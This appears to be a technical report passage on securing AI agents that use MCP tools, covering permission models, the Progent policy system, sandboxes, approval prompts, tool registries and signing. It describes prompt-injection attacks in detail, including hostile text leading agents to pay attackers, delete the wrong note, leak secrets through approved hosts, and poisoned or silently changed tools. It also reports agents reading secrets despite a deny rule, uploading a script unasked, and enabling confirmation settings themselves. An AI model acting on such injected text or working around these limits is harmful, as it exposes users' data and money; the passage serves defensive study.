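CaMeL and FIDES decide whether to allow a tool call partly by tracking where its data came from. Permissions are simpler and much older. A permission lets an agent or tool perform a specified kind of action on specified data, and ordinary software enforces it whatever text the model has read. Security engineers try to give each program only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. This is harder with an agent because its job changes with every request.

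### Paying an invoice under four permission models

Suppose an office manager has an agent connected to a mailbox, a file store and the company's bank account. The manager asks it to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm, an approved supplier that is owed $480. An attacker might use hostile text to make the agent email the customer list to a stranger or pay $900 into the attacker's account. Or someone at the printing firm might have changed the invoice amount to $840.

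If the company lets the agent do everything the manager can do, the agent's permissions allow all three attacks. Coding agents often work roughly like this. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper that compares agents to operating systems, finds that credentials kept in environment variables and configuration files pass to every tool process, sub-agent and MCP server the agent starts.

Or the company could give each integration fixed scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". If the agent can read mail and make payments but can't send mail or open the file store, the customer list is safe. Both payment attacks still work, because the permission to pay covers any recipient and any amount. A developer can enforce such limits by running each tool under a separate account. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent for investigating intrusions that is set up this way, so that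 if it is misled, it still can't use a capability the tool's account lacks.

With rules on individual tools and arguments, the company could allow payments only to approved suppliers and up to $1,000. That would stop the payment to the attacker. But the rule has to suit every invoice the company pays, so it would also allow the $840 payment to the printer.

Finally, the company could grant permission for a single payment of up to $480 to the printer, which expires when the task ends. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends short-lived credentials and a check on every tool call, and this grant would need both. It would block payment of the altered invoice if the $480 limit came from the manager or a purchase order. If the software took the amount from the invoice, the grant would be for $840.

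| Permission model | Email the customer list | Pay $900 to the attacker | Pay $840 on the altered invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed scopes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rules on tools and arguments | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Grant for one task | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if the limit comes from a trusted source |

### Authorisation in MCP

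MCP mainly supports fixed scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. When a client first contacts a protected remote server, it goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a request, and the server rejects it. The reply tells the client how to find an authorisation server and may list the scopes it needs, such as `files:read`.
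2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in a browser, and the user approves the request.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string that represents the grant.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it has the necessary scopes and that it is meant for this server.

The check on the intended server is meant to stop services from reusing one another's tokens. If any service accepted any token, a malicious server could use the token a user had given it to enter the user's other accounts. An MCP server must therefore reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass the client's token on. For example, an invoice server that looks something up in the accounting system needs a separate token for that system.

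*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes how one large company gets such tokens. A central gateway stands in front of dozens of MCP servers. An agent can exchange the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent, so the logs show who acted for whom. The agent never gets more access than the user's role allows.

Some tools run under a shared company account with wider powers than any one employee has. The gateway checks that the user is entitled to use that account before attaching the account's credentials. Kumar and colleagues point out that without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would gain the account's full powers, which would be another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

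If an agent needs another scope partway through a task, the server should name the missing scope when it refuses the request. The client then requests a token with the new scope and all the old ones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarified this step because agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. Including the old scopes preserves permissions the agent still needs, but it also means that the agent's access tends to grow during a task. A hijacked agent can trigger the same request, and the user would see an ordinary permission prompt for a legitimate service.

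All of this is optional, and local servers take their credentials from the environment instead. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it assessed had no authentication. It attributes this mostly to the defaults, since the quickest way to create a server produces one that accepts requests from anyone.

Developers have also had to handle some of the scoping for each tool themselves. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), a change proposed in March for the official TypeScript kit, would let developers declare each tool's scopes and have the kit check them before the tool runs. The kit apparently had no such feature at the time. Even with it, a scope for making payments wouldn't limit who receives the money.

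### Progent

Rules on arguments can limit the recipient, but someone has to write them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a policy for each request, and ordinary software enforces it. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, depending on its arguments. A policy for the printer's invoice might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
allow  read_invoice   when supplier == "Printer"
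allow  make_payment   when payee == "Printer" and amount <= 480
forbid add_payee
```

The software checks the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the block, so it can try another way to finish the task.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any untrusted text. But some tasks need permissions that the model can't predict at that point. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. One item is to post a summary to Slack, so the agent needs permission to post there. An attacker could request a new permission by email in the same way.

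After a tool returns a result, the model may therefore propose a new policy $P'$ to replace the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the software accepts the change automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

To check this, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) looks for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would block. If it finds one, the change needs approval. An attacker who fools the model can still get it to propose a bad policy, but can't widen the agent's permissions unless someone or something approves the change.

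On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the software automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee only prevents widening without approval, so it contributed nothing to these results. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, which was most of the improvement.

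No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every update that widened it. Only 6% of policy updates needed the reviewer's decision. However, the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, allow unrestricted payments.

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including text that told the model to add the attacker's tools to the policy. These raised the success rate only slightly. Three attacks aren't many, given how badly other defences did once Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's reliance on prompts when a model updates the policy, and recommends that a separate, isolated model judge the changes. The solver deals with part of that problem, but it leaves the difficult decisions to whoever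 approves changes that widen the policy.

### Sandboxes and sites that accept uploads

Progent checks tool calls, but a single call can start a program that reads many files and contacts several websites. With a sandbox, the operating system restricts the program itself, blocking file access and network connections that aren't permitted, whichever command the agent chose.

Vaughan's *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (2026) lists three modes for OpenAI's coding agent. The first lets the agent read files but blocks network access. The second also lets it change files in its workspace, with the network off by default. The third removes the restrictions. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends similar limits for MCP servers: no tool permissions by default, file access only in the working directory, and only the network access the tool needs.

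A rule about a tool can leave a gap that a sandbox would close. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, the developer jankovd describes denying Claude Code's file-reading tool access to a folder of secrets. The secrets still appeared in the agent's output because the rule didn't cover other ways of reading the files. Penligent, a security company, points out that Claude Code's sandbox also has a gap, since it covers shell commands but leaves the built-in file tools to the permission rules. Protecting a file from both shell commands and the file tools therefore requires a sandbox and permission rules.

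Cutting off the network would prevent most leaks, but agents often need it to install software or look something up. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A common compromise is an allowlist, which limits the agent to approved sites.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that this type of confinement limits which hosts a tool can reach, but allows every port and path on an approved host. If a developer approves GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent can also upload to GitHub, because the list can't limit a host to downloads. An attacker could have the agent put a secret in a public file there, and could supply a login so that the agent wouldn't need the user's account. EchoLeak similarly got around a list of approved sites by sending data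 through Microsoft Teams.

Agents can do this without an attacker. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent seeking help with debugging wrote a command to post a script as a GitHub Gist, a small shared file. Anthropic treats this as a leak because the user may consider the script confidential. A stricter filter could inspect each request and refuse uploads, or a company could keep its own copies of the packages it needs and block GitHub. Neither measure would protect the manager's bank account, since the agent can't pay the printer without contacting the bank.

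### Whether anyone asks the user

When rules can't determine whether an action is acceptable, the software can ask the user. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't require applications to enforce this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits. By default, 32 of them ran an ordinary MCP tool call without any approval step. These were 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits.

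The server can also request confirmation by sending a question for the host to show the user. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete files or move money, have no server-side confirmation. They found 168 tools that request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't show the question, 30 of these tools proceed anyway and another 100 accept a confirmation that the model can fill in itself. Some server developers had assumed that the host would request confirmation.

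The researchers then paired destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, nothing ensured that a person would see the tool call. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from documentation.

They also tested what happens when the model is the only safeguard. A user asked an agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained hostile instructions to delete another. Four of the five inexpensive models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 runs, while the fifth never did. On the server that required no confirmation, every deletion the models attempted went through. On the server with a confirmation setting, the models often switched it on themselves, even when the hostile text hadn't mentioned it. Stronger models would probably attempt fewer of these deletions, but the servers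 would still lack a user approval step.

A simple remedy is to ask the user about every tool unless its description marks it as safe. According to Yao and colleagues, this would cut the unapproved share from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive, it would also raise the share of harmless calls that bring up a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remedy also relies on the descriptions, which a malicious server's developer can write to suit the attack.

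### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and says that constant clicking leads them to stop paying close attention. The 93% is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most prompts concern actions the user wants. If one prompt in 1,000 were hostile, a user who always caught it and a user who never did would have acceptance rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. A more useful figure would be how often people reject a hostile request among many ordinary ones, which Anthropic doesn't give.

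Still, there are good reasons to doubt that users catch many harmful actions when asked to approve them. Some approval prompts omit important information, as Cursor's did when it hid the stolen key from the user. Choi and colleagues also got coding agents to display reasons based on forged records. The preview of Anthropic's Chrome extension asked users before making purchases or taking other risky actions, but Willison wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) that it wasn't reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

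Sandboxes and automatic approval both reduce the number of approval prompts. A sandbox can let the agent work freely within fixed limits, while Anthropic's auto mode leaves most approval decisions to classifiers. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for someone who carefully checks every action, because the classifiers miss some dangerous actions. Whether auto mode is the better choice therefore depends on how carefully the user would otherwise have checked each action, and few people can judge this well about themselves.

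### "Always allow"

Users can also avoid prompts by granting lasting permission. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX tested this in Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old and fairly small model. A malicious MCP server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file, such as the `.env` file where developers often keep passwords, and got it without another prompt. The permission evidently covered more than the one file the user had in mind.

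According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has chosen "always allow", and that a model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary. By that reasoning, a stronger model might notice such an attack more often, but the permission would be just as broad.

A saved approval can also last longer than the user remembers. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command or web domain, Claude Code normally saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code drops saved rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

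Narrower permission settings help. Vaughan shows how a Codex user can let a documentation server's search tool run freely while requiring approval every time its file-writing tool runs. But to stop OX's attack, the permission would have had to specify the file as well as the tool.

### When the attacker needs only an allowed action

The altered invoice gets past most of these controls because the manager did ask the agent to pay the printer. Permissions define which actions the agent may take, but an injection can often do its damage through a permitted action. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot was allowed to read the company's files and to write a reply.

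Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs. They excluded two such AgentDojo attacks, in which hostile text causes an agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could put false information in it, which even a person couldn't detect. This is a reasonable limit on a defence's scope, but it means the 1.0% excludes some of the attacks that permissions handle worst.

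The company needs to check the invoice against a record of the correct amount, kept where the printing firm can't edit it. If the approval prompt shows only the $840 charge, the manager has to remember the price to notice the error. If the prompt also showed the $480 from the purchase order, the manager would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

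## What do tool registries check today?

Permissions limit what a tool can do once it is connected to an agent. A company also has to decide which tools to connect, and it may start from a registry, a central list of tool integrations. A registry is also called a directory, catalogue or marketplace, and it can do four jobs.

Suppose the office manager wants to connect the agent to the company's accounting software. A list that offers discovery shows that an MCP server for this software exists and where to get it. An identity check establishes who published the server, so that the manager doesn't install a stranger's copy like the one postmark-mcp users installed. In a review, a person or a program examines the server for malicious or careless behaviour. Enforcement stops the agent from using any server the company hasn't approved. Some lists offer only discovery and an identity check, but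 people can easily take a listing as a sign that someone has reviewed the server.

### The official MCP Registry

A working group in the MCP community began building an official registry in May 2025. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) explains that until then, developers of AI applications often found servers by scraping project pages or copying lists kept by volunteers. Anthropic's Mahesh Murag envisioned that an agent asked about Grafana, a monitoring service, could search the registry, install the official server and finish the task by itself. A person might never see the listing in that case, so any checks would have to happen beforehand or in software.

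The founders of the Model Context Protocol registry left most of those checks out of the first version. The registry stores metadata, such as a server's description, version and location, while the code stays on package registries like npm. Tadas Antanavicius, who announced the project, said it would leave source-code problems to those package registries and postpone code scanning and defences against tool poisoning. Under the project's documentation, code scanning is still left to others, including package registries and marketplaces that build on the registry's data.

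The registry launched as a preview in September 2025. The launch post (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes it as a single source of "self-reported information" for public marketplaces and private company registries. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the registry is still a preview and warns that the operators may reset the data before the full release.

The registry checks that a publisher controls the name a server appears under. The publisher has to prove this through GitHub, the domain's DNS records or the domain's website. A stranger therefore couldn't publish a server under Postmark's domain. But they could probably still publish one called postmark-mcp under a personal GitHub name, and users would have to notice the difference.

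This check has had flaws. For a server that comes as a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, the registry looks for a label in the image that matches the server's name. Without that step, a publisher could list someone else's image as their own. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package*, the registry skipped the step and accepted the listing whenever the site hosting the image replied that it had received too many requests. For other types of package, a failed lookup blocked publication. A second advisory describes login tokens that an attacker could reuse between separate installations of the registry software. MCP's rule about a token's intended server is meant to prevent this type of mistake.

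Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A working server with a serious but accidental vulnerability fits none of those categories, so it can stay. Publishers currently can't delete their own entries.

Once a publisher has listed a version, nobody can edit its metadata, and changing it requires a new version number. This gives reviewers a stable record. For a remote server, though, the record fixes only the address, so the program running there can still change.

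Someone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that hosts the code, then open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. An entry removed from the MCP Registry doesn't disappear everywhere immediately, because other marketplaces keep their own copies of the data. Model Context Protocol suggests that they update those copies about once an hour.

### What the public lists contain

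OX's September 2026 survey of 15,465 public listings found the roughly 117 dead addresses and six expired domains described earlier. Most of the dead addresses are probably abandoned projects. The expired domains are more dangerous. Someone who bought one would receive the old server's requests, and could probably also pass the official registry's domain check and publish a new version under the old name, since that check can only establish who controls the domain now.

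OX also checked where the servers were, and The Hacker News reports that 15.6% of hostnames, or about 795, resolved to addresses outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, because MCP has no way to specify a region. A foreign address is poor evidence of malice, since a French company's server in France would count too. Another 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, used consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so an agent that connects to one may be sending company data to a computer in somebody's home.

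Accounts of the survey differ on its scope. OX's research lead, writing in The Hacker News, refers to five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine names three: the official registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry. The Hacker News article also overstates the problem when it says that the marketplaces had no guardrails and no review. In separate, earlier research, OX Security found that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, but that GitHub's managed registry, which was apparently also in the later survey, blocked it.

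*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and concluded that attackers could hijack a substantial number of them because the registries lack a vetted submission process.

### Anthropic's directory

AI companies also run their own directories, which involve more review. Anthropic opened a new submission portal for its Claude directory on 25 September 2026, the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reported. Developers can submit either a plugin (a package of files from GitHub that may contain skills and MCP servers) or a connector (a remote MCP server). Plugins and connectors go through very different checks.

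A plugin developer must first show that their GitHub account can make changes to the repository. Each version then goes through these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. The directory fetches the newest version of the code, checks it against the directory's rules and runs a security scan.
2. The version passes, fails or waits for a human reviewer. If the security scan fails, the developer may see a category such as sending data to an undisclosed destination.
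3. If the version passes, the developer asks to publish it. By default, an Anthropic reviewer then publishes it, although Anthropic can allow later versions of a plugin to go live automatically.
4. If an update fails or is waiting, users keep the last published version. After a failed security scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

Diario TI reports that new plugin listings get human review as well as the automatic checks. For later updates, a person may click "publish" without reading the code closely, since the documentation guarantees a reading only for versions held for review. Still, an update like the one that made postmark-mcp malicious would have to pass a scan before reaching anyone who had installed the plugin from the directory.

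Connectors get much less scrutiny. The developer supplies an address and some information about the company, but doesn't need to provide any code. Anthropic automatically scans the submission for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". A person also reviews some submissions.

Before a connector gets the higher label, "Verified", reviewers test that each of its tools works. Developers can't apply for the label. An automated process selects connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users, so the closest review probably goes to the most useful connectors, which aren't necessarily the riskiest. Anthropic says that the label isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. A Community connector can do as much as a Verified one if the user grants it the same access, though Claude first displays a reminder that nobody has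 reviewed it in depth.

Users can also add connectors that aren't listed in the directory. Anyone with a connector's address can add it as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

Anthropic accepts local MCP servers only as part of a plugin, and their code goes through the security scan. The scan doesn't cover a remote server's code, which stays on the developer's machines, so a malicious developer would have good reason to keep the harmful part there. If a plugin relies on a remote server that its developer also runs, the developer has to submit that server separately as a connector.

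### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI requires more proof of identity. *Remote MCP server review requirements* states that a developer must verify a personal or business identity before publishing a plugin under that name. The developer must also prove control of the server's domain by placing a code from OpenAI at a specified address on it.

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the review team then receives a test account, a video and eight test cases. The plugin should complete the request in five of the cases and should not act in the other three, for instance when someone asks a note-taking plugin to transfer $100. These cases could reveal a plugin that does more than it should, but they are a weak test for deliberate malice because the developer chooses them.

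OpenAI also compares each tool's labels with what the tool does, and may reject a plugin that marks a tool as read-only when the tool can change something. This check is useful because applications can rely on these labels to decide whether to ask the user for approval.

After publication, OpenAI scans the server's tools every day and compares them with the approved definitions, which include the descriptions the model reads. It judges each tool separately. A deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks. If a changed tool fails, users keep the old definition.

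This directly defends against the rug pulls that Invariant Labs warned about. How well it works depends on whether the automated checks recognise a poisoned description. It can't detect a change to the server's code that leaves the definition the same, because OpenAI keeps a copy of only the definition. The daily scan would therefore miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp.

A tool's results can change without a new submission to the registry, so registry checks don't cover hostile text that a legitimate plugin returns.

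### Docker's catalogue

Docker, which makes software for packaging programs into containers, reviews the code of local MCP servers. Each local server's entry in its registry specifies one exact revision of the source code (Docker, 2025). Every night, a program looks for newer revisions and proposes an update for each server that has one. AI agents running on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then read the changes and write a report with a risk rating. A critical finding blocks the update, while high and medium findings produce warnings.

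These reviewers are also agents that read untrusted content. A malicious developer could write a code comment telling them to approve the update, so Docker treats the reviewers as untrusted too. They can read a temporary copy of the code but can't alter it. They have no direct internet access and no passwords or keys, and the software keeps only two files from their output. A successful injection could still produce a false report, but it couldn't steal anything or change the code.

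In December 2025, Docker's staff were reading all the reports themselves but hoped eventually to approve most updates automatically. The agents had found several mistakes with security implications and nothing malicious, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they would catch a well-hidden attack.

Docker's catalogue also labels servers as coming from a known publisher or from the community. Separately, according to Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs*, Docker builds most of the servers in the catalogue itself and attaches a signed list of their components. Users' software can check the signatures when a server starts, but users have to switch this on. Docker doesn't control the build of servers that outside developers package, so users of those servers rely more on the container to limit any damage.

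### Private registries and allowlists

A company can go further than a public directory and permit only the servers on its own list. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* describes an open-source platform from Stacklok that lets an administrator choose which servers a team may use. The platform runs each server in its own container, with minimal permissions and none of the user's local passwords or keys.

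Those limits work without much preparation, but until the company connects ToolHive to the system that manages its employees' accounts, it has "a sandbox and not much else", according to Help Net Security. With the connection in place, the company can control who may use which server, check every request against a policy, and log each one.

Stacklok also maintains a ready-made list of servers. Its *Registry criteria* requires them to be fully open source and lists other things to look for, such as fixed dependencies, security scanning and active maintainers. An issue left unanswered for three or four weeks is a red flag. Most of these criteria help identify well-run projects, but they would be less useful for detecting a capable attacker who keeps a project well maintained. Stacklok lists a scoring system and regular re-evaluation only as future considerations. *Inside Dockyard* describes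 a separate process for servers the company packages itself, which adds security scanners and signatures.

Approving a whole server may be too broad, since one server can offer both harmless and dangerous tools. JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes a company registry that controls both which servers are allowed and which tools within them. The office manager's company could allow a mail server's reading tool but not its sending tool. JFrog's system runs each server with the permissions of whoever is using it, so a hijacked agent can't exceed that person's access, though that access may be enough for the attacker, as with the altered invoice.

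The table compares these services. The last column shows whether a service can stop a tool from running or only leave it off a list.

| Service | Publisher identity | Code scan | Human review | Updates | Remote servers | Blocking at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | None | For removals only | New version number, no code scan | Listed by address | No |
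| Anthropic plugins | Write access to the GitHub repository | Every version | New listings and held versions | Scanned before release | Submitted separately as connectors | Limited: delisting may remove installed copies |
| Anthropic connectors | Company details from the developer | Policy scan, no server code | Some listings, including all "Verified" ones | Developer can change tools after review | Yes | No: users can add unlisted connectors |
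| OpenAI plugins | Verified person or business, and domain | Skills and tool definitions, not remote server code | Review team tests submissions | Daily automated check of tool definitions | Yes | Holds back new or changed tools until they pass |
| Docker catalogue | "Known publisher" or community label | AI review of local servers | Staff make the final decision | Each new revision reviewed | Revision pinning covers local servers only | Optional signature check |
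| ToolHive | Origin checks among the listing criteria | Scanning among the listing criteria | Administrator chooses the servers | Regular re-evaluation not yet in place | Mainly built to run servers in its own containers | Yes, with per-request rules once connected to company accounts |

### Knowing which tools are in use

An allowlist can block only connections that pass through the software enforcing it. If a developer adds a server directly to a coding agent's configuration file, the company may not know the server exists.

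Even finding out how many MCP servers a company uses can be difficult. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a reader who checked several of Microsoft's administration consoles. The page for Copilot connectors showed 122 MCP connections. The AI inventory in Microsoft's security dashboard showed 5 MCP servers, as did the applications page in Defender, Microsoft's security product. A fourth service, meant to discover servers from network traffic, was still under development.

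Both numbers could be correct. The 122 were connectors available or switched on in Copilot, including ones Microsoft enables by default, and employees may never have used most of them. The 5 were servers Defender had detected and classified. Neither list was meant to include everything an agent could reach. This is also one customer's experience. Trent says the pattern isn't unique, but the post gives no figures for other companies.

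Trent recommends combining all the available sources into one record for each server. The record would identify a remote server by its address, and a local one by the command and package that start it. It would also list the server's tools, its owner and whether the company has approved it. Network logs can reveal remote servers that aren't in any catalogue, but not local servers, which exchange messages with the agent inside the same computer. To find those, the company has to read the configuration files on employees' machines, which Defender can do for some agents on Windows and macOS. A security team that used only the dashboard would review the five servers it already knew about and miss any that developers had set up themselves.

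## What would signing and certification add?

A company that has found all its MCP servers still needs to know whether each one is the program it approved, and whether that approval was justified. MCP gives little help with either. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that clients have no built-in way to verify that a tool's description, code and behaviour have not changed since the user authorised it. Researchers and vendors have proposed several additions, but these can prove less than people might expect.

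### What each check proves

A publisher signs a release by using a private key to compute a short code from the exact contents of the package. Anyone with the matching public key can check that code. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this package and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show what the package does, and the user has to know whose key to expect. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, and users would have had no genuine npm release from Postmark to compare them with.

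Build provenance is a record, signed by the service that builds a package, of which revision of the source code it used and how it built the package. A reviewer can then read the public code and know that the package came from it. Stacklok's listing criteria include provenance and a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. An installer that required provenance from Cline's usual build process might have refused the intruder's altered version. But a package built from the workflow files that Khan had found a way to tamper with could have had genuine provenance.

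Pinning a tool's description makes later changes detectable. *ADR 011 Tool Signing*, a design note from the open-source project Assay, describes storing one hash of the description and another of the list of arguments the tool accepts. A matching hash proves only that the text hasn't changed, so pinning doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it.

A permission declaration lists what a tool should be able to do, such as read invoices. On its own, it is only the publisher's claim. It limits the tool if the host or the operating system blocks everything else, which is possible for a program on the user's own machine. It can also help a reviewer notice requests that need an explanation, such as a calculator asking for network access.

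Certification adds a person's or company's judgement. Software can check that a certificate is genuine and applies to this version, but it can't check whether the reviewer did a good job.

### An update under ETDI

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) combines several of these checks in an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, arguments, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new, signed version.

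One of the paper's examples is a tool called Daily Wallpaper, whose version 1.0 has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Suppose the publisher releases version 1.1, which also needs to read the user's photos:

1. The publisher adds the new permission to the definition, changes the version number and signs the result.
2. The user's client checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and rejects the definition if the check fails.
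3. The client looks up its record of the tool and finds that the user approved version 1.0.
4. Because 1.1 is newer, the client asks the user to approve it, with its new list of permissions.
5. If the user agrees, the client stores the new version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition. If not, it rejects the update.

If the publisher changes the definition but leaves the version number at 1.0, the hash no longer matches and the client prompts for approval again. Under ETDI, each client's policy determines whether it accepts a version older than the approved one. Blocking older versions seems safer, since an old release with a known security flaw would still have a valid signature.

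These checks would detect a server that changes its description after installation. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a demonstration in which a malicious server did this after its second use and got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Under ETDI, the user would have received a new approval request. The user would still have to notice what was wrong with the new description, and tools that update often would trigger many approval requests for harmless changes. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the process needs careful design to remain usable.

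ETDI is less effective against another version of the Daily Wallpaper example, in which the operator changes the program on the server so that it searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The definition still describes version 1.0 with the same permissions, so the signature and hash both match and the client doesn't prompt the user.

Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it returns. The hash would reveal whether a server had started requesting different data. But a server can secretly keep a copy of everything it receives without changing its contract. A sandbox could keep the wallpaper tool out of the Documents folder, because those files are on the user's machine. It couldn't protect invoices sent to a remote accounting server, which needs them to do its job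 and can misuse them after they arrive.

Local servers can have a similar problem if they download part of their code each time they run. *MCP-38* lists this among its attack scenarios. The signature on the installed package stays valid whatever the download contains.

### A signed tool that leaks data

An attacker doesn't need to alter a signed release that is malicious from the start. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tests this with a tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool does its job, but a hidden routine keeps data from earlier calls and adds it to the tool's next request to its text-recognition service. A salary sheet from one call can be sent with an invoice from the next, although the company has cleared the service to see only the invoice. The attacker benefits if they can read what the service receives, as a publisher that also runs the service easily can.

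The researchers ran the tool under Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence that limits which files a tool can read and which hosts it can contact. Its strongest configuration blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved host in all three trials, but the hidden routine leaked data in all three trials of every configuration because it used only the approved host. The researchers also generated 91 variants of the attack. An allowlist of hosts stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own host and none of the 20 that used an approved one.

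A proposed defence called germline execution doesn't depend on finding the hidden code. The software keeps a clean instance of the running tool that never receives user data. For each call, it makes one or more copies of that instance, gives each copy only the data its destination may see, and discards the copies afterwards. The hidden code still runs, but it can't send data it never received. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with disclosures in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

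Like CaMeL and FIDES, germline execution depends on the company labelling its data correctly. It can't control a program on someone else's server, and it doesn't cover harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. So it might not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the malicious line only added a recipient to emails that Postmark's service was meant to receive.

### Proposals for admitting servers

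Some proposals specify what a host should check before it connects to a server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that the company Enclawed uses in its own agent software. A server publishes a small signed statement at a fixed web address, giving its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before using any of the server's tools, the host checks that the signature is valid, that it trusts the signer to approve that level of sensitivity, and that the level is high enough for the task.

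The host then allows only the tools that the operator has listed for that server. In Metere's example, an agent can search a Gmail account and create drafts, but the host would refuse a request to delete every message, even if Google's server offered a tool for it. Google doesn't publish a signed statement of this kind, so the restriction comes from a signed configuration on Enclawed's side. The tool list is therefore useful even without the cooperation of the server's operator. In Enclawed's open version, however, failed checks of a server's statement produce only warnings.

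Metere states that the system doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving through its approved tools and doesn't inspect the content that passes through the connection.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions and individual messages, with measures to stop an attacker from resending a recorded message. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not an adopted standard. Sharif's August 2026 revision expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

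The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages and giving them expiry times. A signature can show whether someone altered a message between the server and the client, but it can't make the content trustworthy. If a stranger sends a hostile email, an uncompromised mail server will still put a valid signature on the tool result that contains it.

### Three levels of certification

SOCRadar, a security vendor, proposes three levels of certification for MCP servers. It compares the scheme to the certificate authorities that browsers rely on to identify websites. The last column shows how each level would apply to the malicious version of postmark-mcp.

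| Level | Checks | What they might have found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic scan of the code and verification of the publisher's identity | A suspicious email address in the code, or a publisher with no connection to Postmark |
| 2 | Tests of the server's behaviour and a review of its declared permissions | The blind copy, if the testers inspected an outgoing email |
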